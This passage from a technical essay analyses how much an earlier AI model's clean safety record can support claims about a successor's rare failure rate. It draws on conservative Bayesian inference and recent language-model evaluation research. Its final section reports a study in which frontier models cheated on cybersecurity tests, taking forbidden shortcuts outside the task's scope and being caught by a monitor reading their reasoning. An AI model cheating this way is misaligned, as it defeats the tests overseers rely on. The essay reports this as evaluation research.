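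A more accurate estimate of B's failure rate can still support a false claim about B. Suppose A almost never fails and the developer copies A's rate, estimating zero for B. If B's true rate is p, the squared error is p², compared with an average of p/n when the developer uses B's own observed rate. Copying A is more accurate whenever p is below 1/n, or 1 in 3,000. If B fails in 2 of every 10,000 sessions, twice the rate the developer wants to claim, the typical error is 2 in 10,000 from copying A and 2.6 in 10,000 from using B's test.

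Machine-learning researchers study a related problem in which the source of the data changes gradually. How much old data it is best to use depends on how fast the source changes. In *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, Mazzetto and Upfal (2023) developed a method that does not require knowing this speed and has almost as low an error as a method given the speed in advance. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) applies an adaptive approach to estimating the probabilities of separate outcomes, and uses the data to estimate the statistical error.

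These results are compatible with the theorems on intervals, because a method can be nearly as accurate as a better-informed one when both are inaccurate. General guarantees of this kind are also loose for rare failures. The part of the error due to chance typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of sessions. For 3,000 sessions, 1/√n is about 2 percentage points, nearly 200 times the failure rate the developer wants to claim.

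### Averaging over plausible changes

Bayesians can reply that a developer doesn't need a guarantee for every possible change. A 74% error rate at one value of B's failure rate matters little if new versions almost never have that failure rate. If the prior accurately describes how versions change, a 95% posterior bound will be correct for 95% of new versions on average. Kopp-Schneider and colleagues are sympathetic to this view and suggest that the main question is whether to trust the prior information. They note that the FDA has accepted historical controls in epilepsy trials even though the type I error rate could reach 100%.

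The reply works well if changes follow a bell curve. Suppose A's true rate is 1 in a million and s, the typical change between versions, is 2. About 1.1% of new versions would fail in more than 1 in 10,000 sessions, as would 0.6% of those that had no failures in a 3,000-session test. With s = 3, the two figures are 6.2% and 2.6%. One change in twenty would then raise or lower the failure rate by a factor of more than about 360, but the developer's claim would still be wrong less than 5% of the time.

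It works less well if most versions hardly change but a few jump to a failure rate just above 1 in 10,000. If the other versions never fail and more than about 1 version in 15 makes such a jump, the claim would be wrong in more than 5% of the cases in which B passes cleanly. To be 95% confident that jumps are rarer than that, a developer would need about 44 past version changes without one, which would take nine or ten years at one release every ten to twelve weeks.

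The rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to successful products is less demanding, but it would still require 14 good changes in a row, or about three years of releases. Five were enough for the mixtures considered earlier because those mixtures spread the bad versions over a wide range of failure rates, so B's test would catch many of the bad versions. In every case, each past version also needs a record long enough to show that it didn't jump.

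The average is therefore only as reliable as the developer's knowledge of moderately bad versions, which are the hardest to detect and perhaps the least well documented. Calderazzo and colleagues point out that errors at improbable values have little effect on the average unless the assumed prior is wrong. They see reasonable error rates across all feasible values as protection against a wrong prior. A developer who relies on an average should also report the worst case.

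The acceptable error rate also depends on how much harm each mistake does. Calderazzo and colleagues note that an error limit can represent the ratio of these harms. A limit of 5% treats a wrong approval as 19 times as bad as a wrong rejection. Under a flat prior that ignores A's record, B would still have a 74% chance of exceeding 1 in 10,000 after its clean test. Approving it would make sense only if delaying a good model were nearly three times as bad as releasing a bad one.

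### What a developer can still do

One option is to assume a limit on the change. Suppose B's failure rate is at most R times A's. If B's rate is p, A's is at least p/R, and the probability that both records are clean is at most about

e^(−(1,000,000/R + 3,000) × p)

Setting this to 5% gives

upper bound for B = 3/(1,000,000/R + 3,000)

This is the same as the bound with a discount weight of 1/R. The 0.027 threshold therefore amounts to assuming that B is at most 37 times as bad as A. If that is true, and the developer announces the bound only when both records are clean, the bound will be wrong at most 5% of the time over repeated records of both models. The earlier proof doesn't apply, because it relied on A being almost perfect while B failed nearly once in 1,000 sessions.

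A factor of 37 is much larger than the changes in hateful content between successive OpenAI models, which were at most about 3.3-fold. But those failures were common enough to measure, and rarer ones may change more. The developer needs the limit only to rule out the combination in which A's rate is below 1 in 370,000 and B's is above 1 in 10,000, so it doesn't have to hold at other rates.

A developer can also use a set of priors and report the highest bound that any of them gives. In the earlier mixture example, the five alternatives led to bounds from 3 to 350 in a million, so a developer who found all of them reasonable would report 350 in a million. The set can't include every possible prior. If it did, no test could produce a useful bound, because someone who is certain that B fails often will remain certain after any number of clean sessions. The developer therefore has to say which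 priors it excluded and why.

Armstrong and Kolesár similarly recommend showing results for a range of plausible limits on roughness. They did this with data on 6,558 elections to the US House of Representatives, estimating how much a party's narrow win helped it in the next election. Over most of the range, the estimates stayed between 5.8 and 7.4 percentage points, so readers who disagreed about the limit would reach similar conclusions about the size of the effect. The choice of prior matters much more for B, where the five bounds differ by a factor of more than 100.

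A developer can also leave the judgement to the reader by reporting a tipping point. *Testing for treatment effect twice using internal and external controls* defines a clinical trial's tipping point as the amount of bias at which its conclusion would no longer hold. If that much bias is implausible, the conclusion is robust. The paper also proposes testing both with and without the external data, with a small correction for running two tests. Testing both ways would not help B, because its 3,000 sessions can't support the claim on their own.

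For B, the tipping point is a discount weight of 0.027, or a 37-fold increase in the failure rate. A reader who thinks a larger increase is plausible should reject the claim. The developer can make the claim more robust by testing B further. The tipping point rises to a 50-fold increase with 10,000 clean sessions, 100-fold with 20,000, and about 1,000-fold with 29,000. By then, A's record hardly matters.

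## Worst-case inference from a claim of improvement, 2011 to 2025

A developer who reports the worst result from a set of priors still has to decide which priors belong in the set. Conservative Bayesian inference, a method from software reliability research, includes every prior that agrees with a few stated beliefs. The assessor (the person judging whether a system is safe enough) states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1 in a million. The method then finds the prior in the set that gives the least confidence in the safety claim after accounting for the test results.

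Bishop and colleagues introduced worst-case inference in 2011, according to Salako and Zhao (2022), *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. The early work dealt with one system at a time. From 2020, researchers also applied the method to a system that replaces an older one, as with A and B.

### One system on its own

Let u be the upper bound the assessor wants to claim, which is 1 in 10,000 for B. Let ε be the engineering goal, a stricter failure rate that the developers aimed for, and let θ be the assessor's confidence before testing that the system meets this goal. After n clean sessions, the worst-case confidence that the failure rate is at most u is

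θ × (1 − ε)^n / (θ × (1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ) × (1 − u)^n)

This comes from a prior with only two possible failure rates. One is exactly ε, with probability θ, because a system that barely meets the goal is less likely to pass a test than a better one. The other is just above u, with probability 1 − θ, because a lower rate would satisfy the claim and a system with a higher rate would be more likely to fail the test.

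If the developer is 90% confident that B fails at most once in a million sessions, B's 3,000 clean sessions raise the confidence that it fails at most once in 10,000 sessions to 92%. Reaching 95% takes about 7,500 clean sessions, a quarter of the 30,000 that the 3/n rule requires.

Salako and colleagues do the same calculation for a self-driving car. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, and the car's developers aim for one per 10 billion. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car meets that target needs 75.5 million miles without a fatal accident to be 95% confident that it is at least as safe as a human driver. Under the 3/n rule, the assessor would need 300 million miles.

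Salako and Muhammad (2025) explain in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* that the assessor's beliefs are the stated conditions, and that a prior with only two possible failure rates, which nobody believes, is merely the least favourable one that meets them. They add that "conservative" always refers to a particular claim. For instance, the worst prior for an upper bound differs from the worst prior for the chance of getting through the next thousand sessions.

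### Replacing a system with a better one

In *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues used the records of earlier similar systems to support claims that a new one is free of faults. In *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) later considered a single predecessor. Their typical case is a nuclear plant that replaces its custom-built protection system with a new one that does the same job.

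One added belief, the confidence in improvement φ, connects the two systems. It is the probability that the new system B's failure rate is no higher than the old system A's. Regulators already accept informal versions of this belief. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to the old one, and the FDA has a simplified approval route for medical devices substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

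Littlewood and colleagues calculated B's expected failure rate instead of an upper bound. If the assessor knows A's rate exactly, the worst-case expected rate for B before any testing is

1 − (1 − A's rate) × φ

With a nearly perfect A and φ = 0.95, B's worst-case expected failure rate is about 5%, because the stated beliefs allow B to fail every time if it is worse than A. Testing B soon rules that out, but it can lower the rate only so far. Suppose the assessor is 99% sure that A fails in at most 1 of every 1,000 sessions and 90% sure that B is no worse. B's worst-case expected rate is 1.04 in 1,000 after 1,000 sessions without a failure, and 1 in 1,000 after 10,000. More tests cannot lower it further, because the assessor never said that A might be better than 1 in 1,000.

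This floor disappears if the assessor has some confidence that A is perfect, meaning that it never fails. If the assessor also gives A a 50% chance of being perfect, B's worst-case expected rate after 10,000 clean sessions is 37 in a million. Such a belief can be reasonable for simple protection software that engineers have checked line by line, but it would be hard to defend for a language model, which chooses its words partly at random.

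Littlewood and colleagues also warn against a shortcut that looks cautious. An assessor who is certain that B is no worse than A might use the distribution for A's failure rate as the prior for B, then update it with B's tests. In one of their examples, A's distribution has a mean of about 1 in 1,000, and B completes 100,000 sessions without a failure. The shortcut gives B an expected failure rate of 9 in a million, but the worst case is 26 in a million.

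Even a developer who is certain that B is no worse than A should not tighten A's upper bound by adding B's clean sessions to A's million, because B might be better than A only where A is bad. A very bad B would probably fail its test, but a somewhat bad B may well pass, so a clean test removes less doubt than it would if B had A's distribution.

### The 2021 bound

In 2021, Salako and colleagues turned from the expected rate to upper bounds. In one version of their result, the assessor has confidence θ that A meets the goal ε and confidence φ that B is no worse than A, and states nothing else about B. Let nA and nB be the numbers of clean sessions, and let p0 be the lowest failure rate that either version could possibly have. The worst-case confidence that B's rate is at most u is G/(G + H + J), where

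G = (φ + θ − 1) × (1 − ε)^(nA + nB)

H = (1 − φ) × (1 − p0)^nA × (1 − u)^nB

J = (1 − θ) × (1 − u)^(nA + nB)

Each term is the prior probability of one situation multiplied by the probability that both records would then be clean.

In G, A meets its goal and B is no worse than A, so B meets the goal too. A misses the goal with probability 1 − θ, and B is worse than A with probability 1 − φ. G therefore has a probability of at least φ + θ − 1, which is its value if these two events never happen together. In the worst case, both versions are exactly at the goal.

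In H, B is worse than A. In the least favourable case, A is as good as it could be and B fails slightly too often. In J, A misses its goal and B is no worse than A, but both have failure rates just above u.

For the car, A and B are two cities, and φ is the confidence that driving in city B is no more dangerous than in city A. With φ = 0.95 and no miles in city A, the formula requires 122 million clean miles in city B. This is more than the 75.5 million for a single system, because the assessor no longer has a separate belief that the car meets its goal in city B. The requirement is lowest, at 18 million, with 529 million clean miles in city A. If φ were 0.96, a city A record of about that length would make testing in city B unnecessary, so an assessor would need to know φ quite precisely.

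The requirement rises again beyond 529 million clean miles in city A. It is 112 million miles at 10 billion and about a billion at 100 billion.

### When a longer clean record lowers confidence

The same reversal occurs with A and B, for example when θ = 0.9, φ = 0.95, the goal is 1 in a million, the target is 1 in 10,000 and the best possible rate is zero.

| A's clean sessions | Confidence in B after 3,000 clean sessions | Clean sessions B needs for 95% |
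|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 12,200 |
| 10,000 | 93% | 6,800 |
| 53,000 | 95.6% | 1,800 |
| 100,000 | 95.4% | 2,100 |
| 1,000,000 | 89% | 11,200 |
| 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 102,000 |

Compared with having no record from A, A's actual record of a million sessions barely reduces the number of tests B needs, and a record longer than about 1.1 million sessions increases it. If A had ten million clean sessions, B would need more than three times as many tests as the 3/n rule requires when A's record is ignored.

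Before any testing, G has a probability of 0.85 and H has 0.05, so the odds are 17 to 1 in B's favour. B's clean test raises them to about 23 to 1, because a good B is 1.35 times as likely to pass as a B that fails once in 10,000 sessions. A's record soon makes the probability of J negligible, since an A that failed once in 10,000 sessions would almost certainly have failed by now.

But A's clean record also favors H over G. In G, A fails on average once in a million sessions, so it has only a 37% chance of completing a million without a failure. In H, A never fails. A million clean sessions therefore multiply the odds of G against H by 0.37, which leaves them at about 8 to 1, or 89%. After ten million clean sessions, the factor is about 1/22,000. The assessor is then almost sure that A is perfect and, because a perfect A always comes with a bad B in this prior, that B is bad.

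The stated beliefs don't rule out this combination. They include the belief that B is probably no worse than A, but not that this remains probable if A turns out to be extremely good.

A developer can't avoid the problem by counting only the first 53,000 of A's sessions, because under this prior the remaining sessions are evidence against B. The developer also can't legitimately try several sets of beliefs and keep the one with the best result, which Salako and colleagues call "an unethical and dangerous practice".

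### A flaw or a missing belief

Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to a prior in which an excellent A implies an inadequate B, because experience would not usually support it. They suggest three explanations for an absurd worst case. The assessor may have left out a belief that the evidence supports, or may have mistranslated the evidence into mathematics. The absurd prior may also be an extreme example of a class of plausible priors, in which case the assessor has no right to exclude it just because the conclusion is unpleasant.

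In most cases, a missing belief is the best explanation for the reversal. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, identified a belief that removes the reversal. Under this belief, which they call unconditional improvement, the probability that B is at least as good as A is φ, whatever A's true failure rate is. Learning that A is excellent then doesn't reduce the confidence that B is at least as good.

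They assumed confidence θ that each version meets its goal, and worked out what happens as A's clean record grows without limit. The worst-case confidence in B approaches

φ × (1 − ε)^nB / (φ × (1 − ε)^nB + (1 − φ) × (1 − u)^nB)

This is the single-system formula with φ in place of θ. It gives 96% confidence that B meets the goal, compared with 92% when B's own test is combined with a direct belief of 90%. The advantage is largest when B's record is short. After 30,000 clean sessions from B, both figures are above 99%. If φ is already as high as the confidence a regulator requires, a long enough record for A could in theory replace testing B altogether.

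Whether a developer can honestly state this belief depends on how B was made. If B is A with an extra safety monitor that can only block dangerous actions, every failure of B would also have been a failure of A, so B is no worse than A whatever A's failure rate is. Added parts occasionally cause problems of their own, so some doubt remains, but it has little to do with how good A was.

A newly trained model is more like another of Salako and colleagues' cases, in which better methods produce a replacement from scratch. The evidence then concerns what the old and new methods usually produce. B may be an unusually poor result of a good method, or A an unusually good result of a weaker one. The better A's record looks, the more likely it is that A is unusually good for its method. If A never fails, B can be "no worse" only if it never fails either. For a retrained model, the reversal therefore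 exaggerates a real effect, while assuming unconditional improvement rules that effect out.

The developer could use a weaker belief, because B can stay below 1 in 10,000 without matching a perfect A. Suppose that, whatever A's rate is, there is a 95% chance that B's rate is at most ten times A's or 1 in 100,000, whichever is higher. By the same reasoning, a long clean record for A again leads to a confidence of 96%. This belief allows B to be much worse than A, and is probably the most that a developer could defend after retraining.

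Some confidence that A is perfect would also prevent the collapse. If the developer gave this a 50% probability and kept φ at 0.95, confidence in B would approach 92% as A's record grew. But as noted above, a language model is unlikely to have a failure rate of exactly zero.

### Where φ could come from

Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had assigned a number to φ, although engineers often use the informal argument. For bug fixes, they suggested 0.5 as a cautious choice, since programmers improve a program more often than they damage it. That is too low to help here, because even with unconditional improvement and an endless clean record for A, φ = 0.5 gives only 57% confidence in B after its test.

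Salako and colleagues would base φ on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. For AI models, the four OpenAI models with published failure rates provide three changes. The rate of hateful content rose in two of them, while the rate of disallowed self-harm content fell in all three. Laplace's rule of succession, which extends the rule for unbroken successes to mixed records, estimates the chance of success as

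(successes + 1)/(changes + 2)

This gives φ = 0.4 for hateful content and 0.8 for self-harm. With unconditional improvement, confidence in B after its clean test would be at most 47% for hateful content and 84% for self-harm.

The weaker belief, which allows up to a tenfold increase, does better. No change in either category was larger than about 3.3-fold, so all three count as successes and the rule gives 0.8 for both categories. But three changes are very few, and rarer failures may behave differently.

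To reach 95% confidence in B after its 3,000 clean sessions, the developer needs a φ of about 0.934, which allows about 1 bad change in 15. This matches the earlier example of occasional jumps to a rate just above 1 in 10,000, because the worst-case prior is almost the same as that example once A's record is very long. The developer would again need about 14 good changes in a row.

φ may merely rename the unknown discount weight. *A Contribution to Probabilistic Dependability Assessment* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, 2024) treats the two as parts of one problem. Existing standards and guidelines allow evidence from before a change but don't specify its weight, and the thesis uses conservative Bayesian inference to study how much to discount it.

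φ has two advantages over a directly chosen weight. It doesn't depend on the length of A's record, whereas the right discount weight shrinks as the record grows. It is also a frequency that a developer can check, by counting how many past versions were worse than their predecessors. The developer doesn't need to say how much worse a bad version would be either, because the method assumes the most awkward rate, just above the target.

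The two records at hand aren't enough to set φ. B's clean test raises a φ of 0.95 only to about 0.96, and under unconditional improvement A's record doesn't change it at all. A developer with no history of version changes therefore gains nothing by using φ instead of a discount weight. For a developer with such a history, φ is the better choice, because others can check the count and dispute which past changes resemble this one.

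θ needs support as well. In the example, the developer is 90% confident that A fails at most once in a million sessions before counting any of A's sessions. That is a strong belief, since a flat prior and a million clean sessions would give only 63%. If θ were 0.5, the confidence in B with A's million sessions would be 82% instead of 89%.

### Building confidence in stages

Another way to use a short record is to claim less at first. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini proposed this for self-driving cars in 2022. Salako and Muhammad (2026) call this approach "confidence bootstrapping" in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*. The operator starts with a limited deployment and uses conservative Bayesian inference to calculate a lower bound on the probability of operating without failure for a fixed future period. Each period without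 a failure raises this bound and can justify a larger deployment.

The general solution that Salako and Muhammad published in 2025 shows how this might work for B. Suppose again that the developer is 90% confident that B fails at most once in a million sessions. Before any testing, the worst-case probability that the first 3,000 sessions will be clean is about 90%. After 3,000 clean sessions, the worst-case probability that the next 3,000 will also be clean is 97%, and after 30,000 clean sessions, the probability for the next 3,000 is 99.3%. With a single system, more clean sessions always increase this probability, so there is no reversal.

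Staged release suits a product whose use can grow gradually, and it doesn't rely on A's record. But the developer accepts some risk at each stage, and the first stage depends almost entirely on the prior belief. Staged release is also less useful if one failure would be a disaster, or if the next version arrives before the current one has much of a record.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and Strigini (2024), in *Using Pre Change Operational Evidence For Predicting Post Change Reliability*, reintroduced the older system's record into this kind of forecast. They combined it with some confidence that the design has no faults and some confidence that the change did no harm. They found that the old record can help substantially while there is still little experience with the new system, but that this benefit is limited and depends on how strong the evidence is that the change was safe.

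All these calculations assume that sessions fail independently. Salako and Zhao relaxed this assumption for a single system by letting the result of one session affect the chance of failure in the next. They found situations in which a record with no failures gives less confidence than a record with some. If successes tend to come in runs, a long record without failures may be one lucky run, whereas a few scattered failures suggest that the sessions are independent. They also found that if the assessor's initial confidence is too low, testing is futile, because even good results eventually reduce it.

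In a 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad warn about failure counts that don't distinguish between types of failure. Their example is a self-driving car's monitor, which can fail by braking for no reason or by missing a real danger. They show that an assessor who tries to use such counts cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic claim. A developer who wants to use evidence from an old model therefore has good reason to keep the details of each failure as well as the total.

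## Earlier models as priors in language model evaluation, 2025 to 2026

In 2025 and 2026, several research groups started using other models' results to evaluate new language models. Most wanted to save money, because a single agent task can cost hundreds of dollars to run. Nearly all predicted how often a model answers correctly, which even a short test measures fairly well. Their work gives some idea of how much weight to give other models' results, but only for outcomes far more common than the failures in the running example.

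### How many old answers to count

Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, suggest using an older version's answers as the prior for a newer one, as with A and B. Their method treats each question separately. If the old version tried a question D times, those D results count at full weight alongside the new version's results, so the evaluator sets the prior's strength by choosing D.

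Hariri and colleagues tested the use of old trials as a prior on eight simulated models and left real models for later work. Each simulated model had a fixed probability of answering each of 30 questions correctly, and an "update" drew new probabilities from a slightly shifted distribution. Over 50,000 repetitions, about 86% of the updates changed the order of the models. The researchers then checked how well they could recover the new order using 1 to 16 old trials per question as the prior. Old trials helped while the new versions had few trials of their own. As the new versions accumulated trials, however, priors with the most old trials made the ranking worse than using no prior.

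This result arises because setting D to 16 counts an old record as sixteen new trials, when even a very long record is worth only about two. That limit exists because a simulated update typically changes a model's average accuracy by about 6 percentage points, while one trial of all 30 questions measures that average with a standard error of about 8. All the simulated updates were small, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a new version is very different from the old one.

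A competition at the NeurIPS 2026 conference tested weak priors on real systems. Entrants predicted the probability that an AI system would answer each question in a benchmark correctly, after seeing 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of its graded answers. The organisers scored the predictions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for correct, 0 for wrong). Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time scores 0.25.

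Ergun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation*, condensed 17.7 million public responses into a prior worth just two answers. If m is the success rate from the public results, and the system has answered k of n questions correctly, the prediction is

(2m + k)/(2 + n)

After 31 answers, the prior has only 6% of the weight. The value m is the same model's average on other benchmarks or, if there are too few, the average over all models, so no predecessor is involved. Ergun and colleagues tested the method on 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks, excluding closely related benchmarks from each prior. They did not test whether one model's results predict another's.

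Heavier weights gave worse scores, with the average over all six stages rising from 0.200 with a weight of two answers to 0.209 with eight and 0.229 with 32. The public results added no measurable benefit, since replacing m with 50% gave a very slightly better score. With a weight of two answers, a prior with a mean of 50% is the flat prior. This is weaker evidence against using the public results than it seems, because 46 of the 79 pairs used the overall average, which was already 50.7%.

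Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, entered the same competition with a different prior. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the system's name, a few facts about it and some sample questions, and asked it to estimate the system's accuracy. They gave this estimate the same weight as four answers. In 90 simulated runs of the competition, it lowered the Brier score before the first answer from 0.250 to 0.221. In further simulations on other benchmarks, the gain had almost disappeared after about seven answers. By then, even starting from the system's true accuracy made little difference.

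The prior also helped in trial runs on the competition's hidden benchmarks, where it lowered the error before the first answer in 33 of 39 cases. But it made no measurable difference on eight benchmarks that Shan and colleagues had kept out of development. The researchers didn't use a predecessor's record, although Claude may well have known how earlier versions performed. Claude's knowledge was less useful on eight benchmarks released after its training data ended, where it was hardly better at picking the stronger of two systems than always choosing the newer one.

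### Which models make good sources

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses other models' scores on the same questions to calculate the average score on each question and how strongly models that fail one question tend to fail another, rather than setting a weight by hand. If the new model fails a question, the method also raises its estimate of the chance that the model will fail related questions. It chooses the questions that should most reduce uncertainty about the overall failure rate.

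In one test, they treated Gemini 2.5 Flash as a new model with no earlier results and ran it on 1% of each benchmark. On StrategyQA, a reasoning benchmark, the error in its estimated failure rate was 1.1 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for randomly chosen questions. On GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, it was 1.7 points, compared with 4.0. When they could also use Gemini's results on other benchmarks to choose the source models, they often needed only one or two questions to get within 1 point, 8 to 65 times fewer than the alternative methods needed. Nearly all the evidence then came from other models, as it would for a developer who relied on A's record.

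The study covered 16 models from four developers, and its sources for Gemini 2.5 Flash included later models such as Gemini 3 Pro. It therefore shows that models resemble one another, but not that earlier models predict their successors.

It is also the only one of these studies that tried clearly unsuitable sources. Poorly chosen source models increased the error by up to 100 times. Models from the same developer did not always predict each other well. Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash predicted each other to within 1 point, but Gemma 3 12B, a smaller version of Gemma 3 27B, was among the worst sources, with errors above 10 points, and Gemini 3 Pro produced errors above 7 points.

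Huang and colleagues deal with this by grouping models according to their results on other benchmarks. They use only sources from the new model's group, and make no estimate if the group has fewer than three models. A developer could compare A and B in the same way on common behaviours, such as refusing harmless requests. A large difference would be a good reason to distrust A's record, but a match would be weaker evidence for trusting it, because two models can be equally good at mathematics and still differ in how often they do something dangerous.

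HiBayES is the UK AI Security Institute's software for partial pooling. In the paper *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it on models of about the same age, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rather than on successive versions. The weight given to other models depends on the prior for the spread between models. In the example with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this prior is half-normal with a scale of 0.1 in log odds, which gives 95% probability to a spread below 0.2. Another example, with four models on agent tasks, uses a scale of 0.5.

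A scale of 0.1 does little harm when each model has answered hundreds or thousands of questions, because the answers can outweigh it, but records with no failures can't do this. If the spread were 0.1, the record of one earlier version that failed in 5 of every million sessions could be worth up to 10 million sessions of the new version. The same example also assumes that the models' typical success rate is probably between about 12% and 88%, which puts a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 nine standard deviations from the centre of the prior.

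These settings suit benchmark scores but not rare failures. Luettgau and colleagues recommend simulating data from a prior before using it, which would quickly reveal the problem. They did not test a prior learned from some models on a model unlike those. A follow-up, *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, found that the hierarchical method's estimates of how much extra reasoning helps were about a quarter as sensitive to the amount of data as those from a resampling method. That stability is useful, but it doesn't show whether old models predict new ones.

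Old data can also become less relevant even when the model hasn't changed. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 benchmarks with dated questions, and found that results on older questions predicted results on the next period's questions less accurately. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, the prediction error more than doubled as the data aged from one month to twelve. If A's million sessions cover a year or more, the recent ones probably deserve more weight.

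### Using old results to choose the tests

An evaluator can also use an old record to decide what to test, without counting it as evidence about the new model. In *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Hsu and Shekhar (2026) use earlier models' results to predict which questions a new model will answer correctly, and use those predictions to help choose the next question. They report a confidence sequence, a range for the model's score that remains valid however often the evaluator checks it. If the new model is unlike the old ones, the range narrows more slowly and the evaluator needs more tests, whereas a power prior can lead to a false claim in the same situation.

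*Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (2026) also uses historical results to evaluate new models efficiently, and includes a data set covering more than 4,400 models. ProEval can also search for failures by generating new requests that resemble ones likely to cause them. It found failures at about two to five times the rate of other methods that generate test cases.

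A has no recorded failures, so the developer cannot model tests of B on them. If A had failed a few times, the developer could test B heavily on similar requests and would learn more than from the same number of ordinary sessions. It would then have to correct for how it chose the requests, because the failure rate in such a test is not the rate in normal use.

### Why rare failures are different

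An error of 1 percentage point is small for a benchmark score, but it is 100 times the failure rate that B's developer wants to claim. A method that always predicted zero failures would be within 1 point whether the model never failed or failed in 1 of every 100 sessions. ProEval's safety benchmarks don't test estimates of such rare failures, because they mostly measure whether a model judges harmful content as people do, and disagreements are common.

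The Brier score is even less sensitive to rare failures, so a prior could win the competition easily and still be badly wrong about them. If B fails once in 1,000 sessions and the developer predicts that it never fails, the score is worse by only 0.001 squared, or one in a million, than if the developer had predicted the true rate. The improvement that Shan and colleagues reported, from 0.250 to 0.221, is 29,000 times larger.

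The effect of a bad prior also fades quickly with new answers when both outcomes are common. In the method of Ergun and colleagues, changing the starting estimate from 10% to 90% changes the prediction after 31 answers by only 5 percentage points. For B, however, a prior given the weight of just two sessions can largely determine the result. If the prior's mean failure rate is one half, B's estimated failure rate after 3,000 clean sessions is 3.3 in 10,000, with a 95% upper bound of 10 in 10,000. If the mean is 1 in 1,000, the estimate is 0.7 in a million and the upper bound is far below one in a billion. The second prior puts nearly all its probability on rates extremely close to zero, and clean sessions provide no evidence against such rates.

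A further problem for methods that learn from the differences between models is that there may be no differences. If no source model has ever failed, every score is zero, and so are all the variances and covariances that ProEval calculates. Its prior would then predict with no uncertainty that B never fails, and the formula would leave that prediction unchanged even if B did fail. ProEval was designed for benchmarks on which models fail often enough to be compared, so this isn't a criticism of how Huang and colleagues used it.

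Choosing tests cleverly also helps less when nearly all the outcomes are the same. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) choose each prompt based on what the new model has already done, using no data from other models. This cut the number of runs by 43 to 44% on two agent benchmarks, but by little on 100 harmful requests, where the model behaved the same way almost every time.

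### Estimating the change between versions

A developer can estimate s, the typical change from one version to the next, by running the same behavioural test on successive models. Published results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) allow a rough estimate. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut to the goal by going outside a task's scope or doing something its rules forbid. AISI used a language model to look for cheating in records of its cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, in 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%.

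The log odds of a rate p are ln(p/(1 − p)). For the three models they are −1.81, −2.05 and −1.93, so the changes are −0.25 and +0.12. If changes are equally likely to go up or down, s is the square root of their average square:

s = √((0.25² + 0.12²)/2) = 0.19

(The usual standard deviation, measured around the average of the two changes, is 0.26.) For a common behaviour, an old record can be worth at most 1/(p × (1 − p) × s²) runs of the new model, which reduces to the earlier formula when p is small. At a cheating rate of 12.6%, the limit is about 240 runs, so even a million AISI runs of GPT-5.6 Sol would be worth no more than about 240 runs of the next model.

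That figure is very uncertain. Each model cheated in only 54 to 67 runs, so chance alone would produce changes of about 0.20. If all three models had the same cheating rate, differences at least this large would appear about 45% of the time. After subtracting the part due to chance, the estimate of s is zero, which puts no limit on what the old record is worth. But there are only two changes, and both could easily be small by luck. If changes follow a bell curve, the 95% upper limit for s is 0.82, and at that value the old record is worth at most 13 runs.

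Failure rates from OpenAI's production traffic give two more estimates, although the mix of requests may have changed between models. The table treats those rates as exact, and its last two columns apply each value of s to an old model that fails in 5 of every million sessions.

| Behaviour and models | Number of changes | Estimate of s | 95% upper limit for s | Maximum worth, using the estimate | Maximum worth, using the upper limit |
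|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in AISI's tests, GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 5.3 million sessions | 290,000 sessions |
| Self-harm content, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 6 million sessions | 700,000 sessions |
| Hateful content, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 | 3 | 0.94 | 2.7 | 230,000 sessions | 27,000 sessions |

To support the claim about B, A's record has to be worth 27,000 sessions. All three estimates put its maximum worth far above that, and even the most pessimistic figure in the table just reaches it, which is encouraging for a developer who wants to use old records. The maximum also depends heavily on the choice of series. It differs by a factor of about 26 between the two kinds of content, even though both come from the same four models.

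The cheating series is reasonable evidence against very large changes in one behaviour. With an s of 0.82, 95% of changes would be within a factor of five, so routine tenfold changes in cheating on these tests between similar OpenAI models would be surprising. But two changes are too few to rule out large ones, and all three models belong to the GPT-5 series, so the data include no change of generation. AISI found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thinks training techniques substantially affect how much a model cheats, so a developer that changed its techniques could see a much larger change.

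Better detection may explain part of the latest rise, from 11.4% to 12.6%. AISI's monitor reads a model's reasoning as well as its actions, but AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, so the monitor may have had more to read for GPT-5.6 Sol.

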